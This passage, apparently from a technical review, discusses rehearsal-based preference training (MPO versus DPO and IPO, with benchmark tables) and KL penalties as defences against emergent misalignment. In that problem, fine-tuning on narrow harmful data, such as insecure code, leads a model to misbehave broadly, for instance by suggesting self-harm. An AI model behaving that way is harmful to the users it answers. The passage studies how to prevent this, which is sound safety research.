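$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\right] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{SFT}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

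The first term trains the policy on the preference pairs. The second continues supervised training on the earlier examples. If the reference model imitates those examples well, the second term approximates the forward KL on their prompts. It needs neither a stored reference model nor new samples. An optional third term does the same for pretraining text.

The test used two copies of Mistral-7B. In the supervised stage, one copy learned HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, and the other learned to solve mathematics problems. Both then trained on the Anthropic preference data, which have little to do with either task. GSM8K contains school-level word problems and MATH contains competition problems.

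| Test | Before preference training | DPO | IPO | MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 84.1% | 80.1% | 81.7% | 86.1% |
| GSM8K | 64.8% | 58.9% | 58.5% | 67.1% |
| MATH | 17.0% | 12.9% | 12.2% | 16.0% |

DPO and IPO lost between two and six points on each of the three tests, while MPO lost one point on MATH and gained on the other two. MPO also learned nearly as much as DPO from the preference data. On the two versions of TruthfulQA, a test closer to the subject of those data, MPO scored about one point lower than DPO.

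The experiment shows that rehearsal works for tasks the developer rehearses. It provides little evidence about unfamiliar prompts, because the second term trained the model on examples of the tasks in the table. The gains on HellaSwag and GSM8K also suggest that the model improved through extra practice, since a penalty for moving away from the starting model would at best preserve the original scores. Jiang, Huang and Wei acknowledge that their method can overfit the rehearsed data, and they did not try different weights for the second term.

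The losses under DPO may also be narrower than they look. In another experiment, the supervised stage used preferred responses from the Anthropic data, and DPO then raised the HellaSwag score from 77.3% to 82.0%. The model finished with a score of 80% to 82% whether or not it had first trained on HellaSwag. DPO seems to have removed most of the effect of the specialised training, with no sign of damage to the model's general ability.

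### A KL penalty against emergent misalignment

Some of the strongest evidence about unfamiliar prompts comes from supervised fine-tuning, which uses no preference pairs. Researchers have found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it misbehave much more widely, which they call emergent misalignment. For instance, a model trained to write insecure code may suggest self-harm in response to an everyday question. Because this damage appears on prompts quite unlike the training data, emergent misalignment provides a direct test of whether a penalty applied on training prompts also affects behaviour on other prompts.

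*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways to prevent emergent misalignment, using four datasets of harmful examples about code, law, medicine and security. One defence adds a KL penalty between the model in training and the original model. The penalty compares the two models' next-token probabilities along the responses in the fine-tuning data, much as the penalty in token-level DPO does along preference data, so it is not computed on any general prompts.

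Another defence mixes ordinary helpful answers into the training data. Kaczér and colleagues chose these from a general dataset, first at random and then by a score. The score is high when a group of deliberately misaligned models assign an answer a much lower probability than the original model does, so training on that answer pushes the model away from misalignment. They also removed refusals, because too many made the model's answers incoherent. Their summary ratings were as follows.

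| Defence | Prevents broad misbehaviour | Learns harmless tasks | Learns the narrow behaviour in the data | Stays coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty on the training data | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Random general examples | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Selected general examples | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The KL penalty protected behaviour on unrelated prompts, even though it was applied only to the narrow training data. Because the weights are shared, constraining the model on one kind of prompt can evidently constrain it on others. However, the penalty also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the data. It may have prevented the broad misbehaviour only because the model learned less overall, in which case a lower learning rate or a shorter run might have had a similar effect.

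General examples let the model learn the narrow behaviour without applying it more widely. Like MPO's second term, they act on prompts outside the main training data. Kaczér and colleagues also tried having the original model answer the general prompts, which amounts to a forward KL penalty over a wide range of prompts as well as responses.

The protection a KL penalty provides may not last. Kaczér and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Soligo and colleagues, which found that the misbehaviour spreads after very little further training without the penalty. Soligo and colleagues also argue that general misbehaviour takes a smaller change in the weights than misbehaviour confined to one subject. If they are right, training will tend to produce the general version first unless something penalises it.

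### Faults and changes that the penalty preserves

A penalty for departing from the original model discourages good and bad changes alike. Kaczér and colleagues tested a KL penalty on a harmless synthetic arithmetic task that requires answers quite different from the original model's. It performed poorly, and they conclude that it interferes with learning whenever a new task requires substantially different behaviour. Random general examples did not have this effect. The second penalty had the same drawback in the two-prompt example at the start of this section, where it kept A at 53% on a prompt for which 75% was best.

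The penalty also protects the starting model's faults. Before any fine-tuning, the Llama model that Karouzos and colleagues used gave safe responses to only 38.4% of the cybercrime requests and 32.9% of the violence requests. Supervised training and GRPO on the cybercrime data raised these figures to only 43.9% and 39.5%. With the same penalty weight, GRPO reached 99.8% and 95.6% when it started from a model trained on safe answers and used a reward model that favoured them.

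The penalty cannot be the only reason for the first result, because the reward model changed as well as the starting point. But when a developer starts from an unsafe model and penalises every departure from it, the reward must outweigh the penalty to change each unsafe answer. Applying the penalty to more prompts would also discourage changes to the model's answers on requests for which the developer has no preference data.
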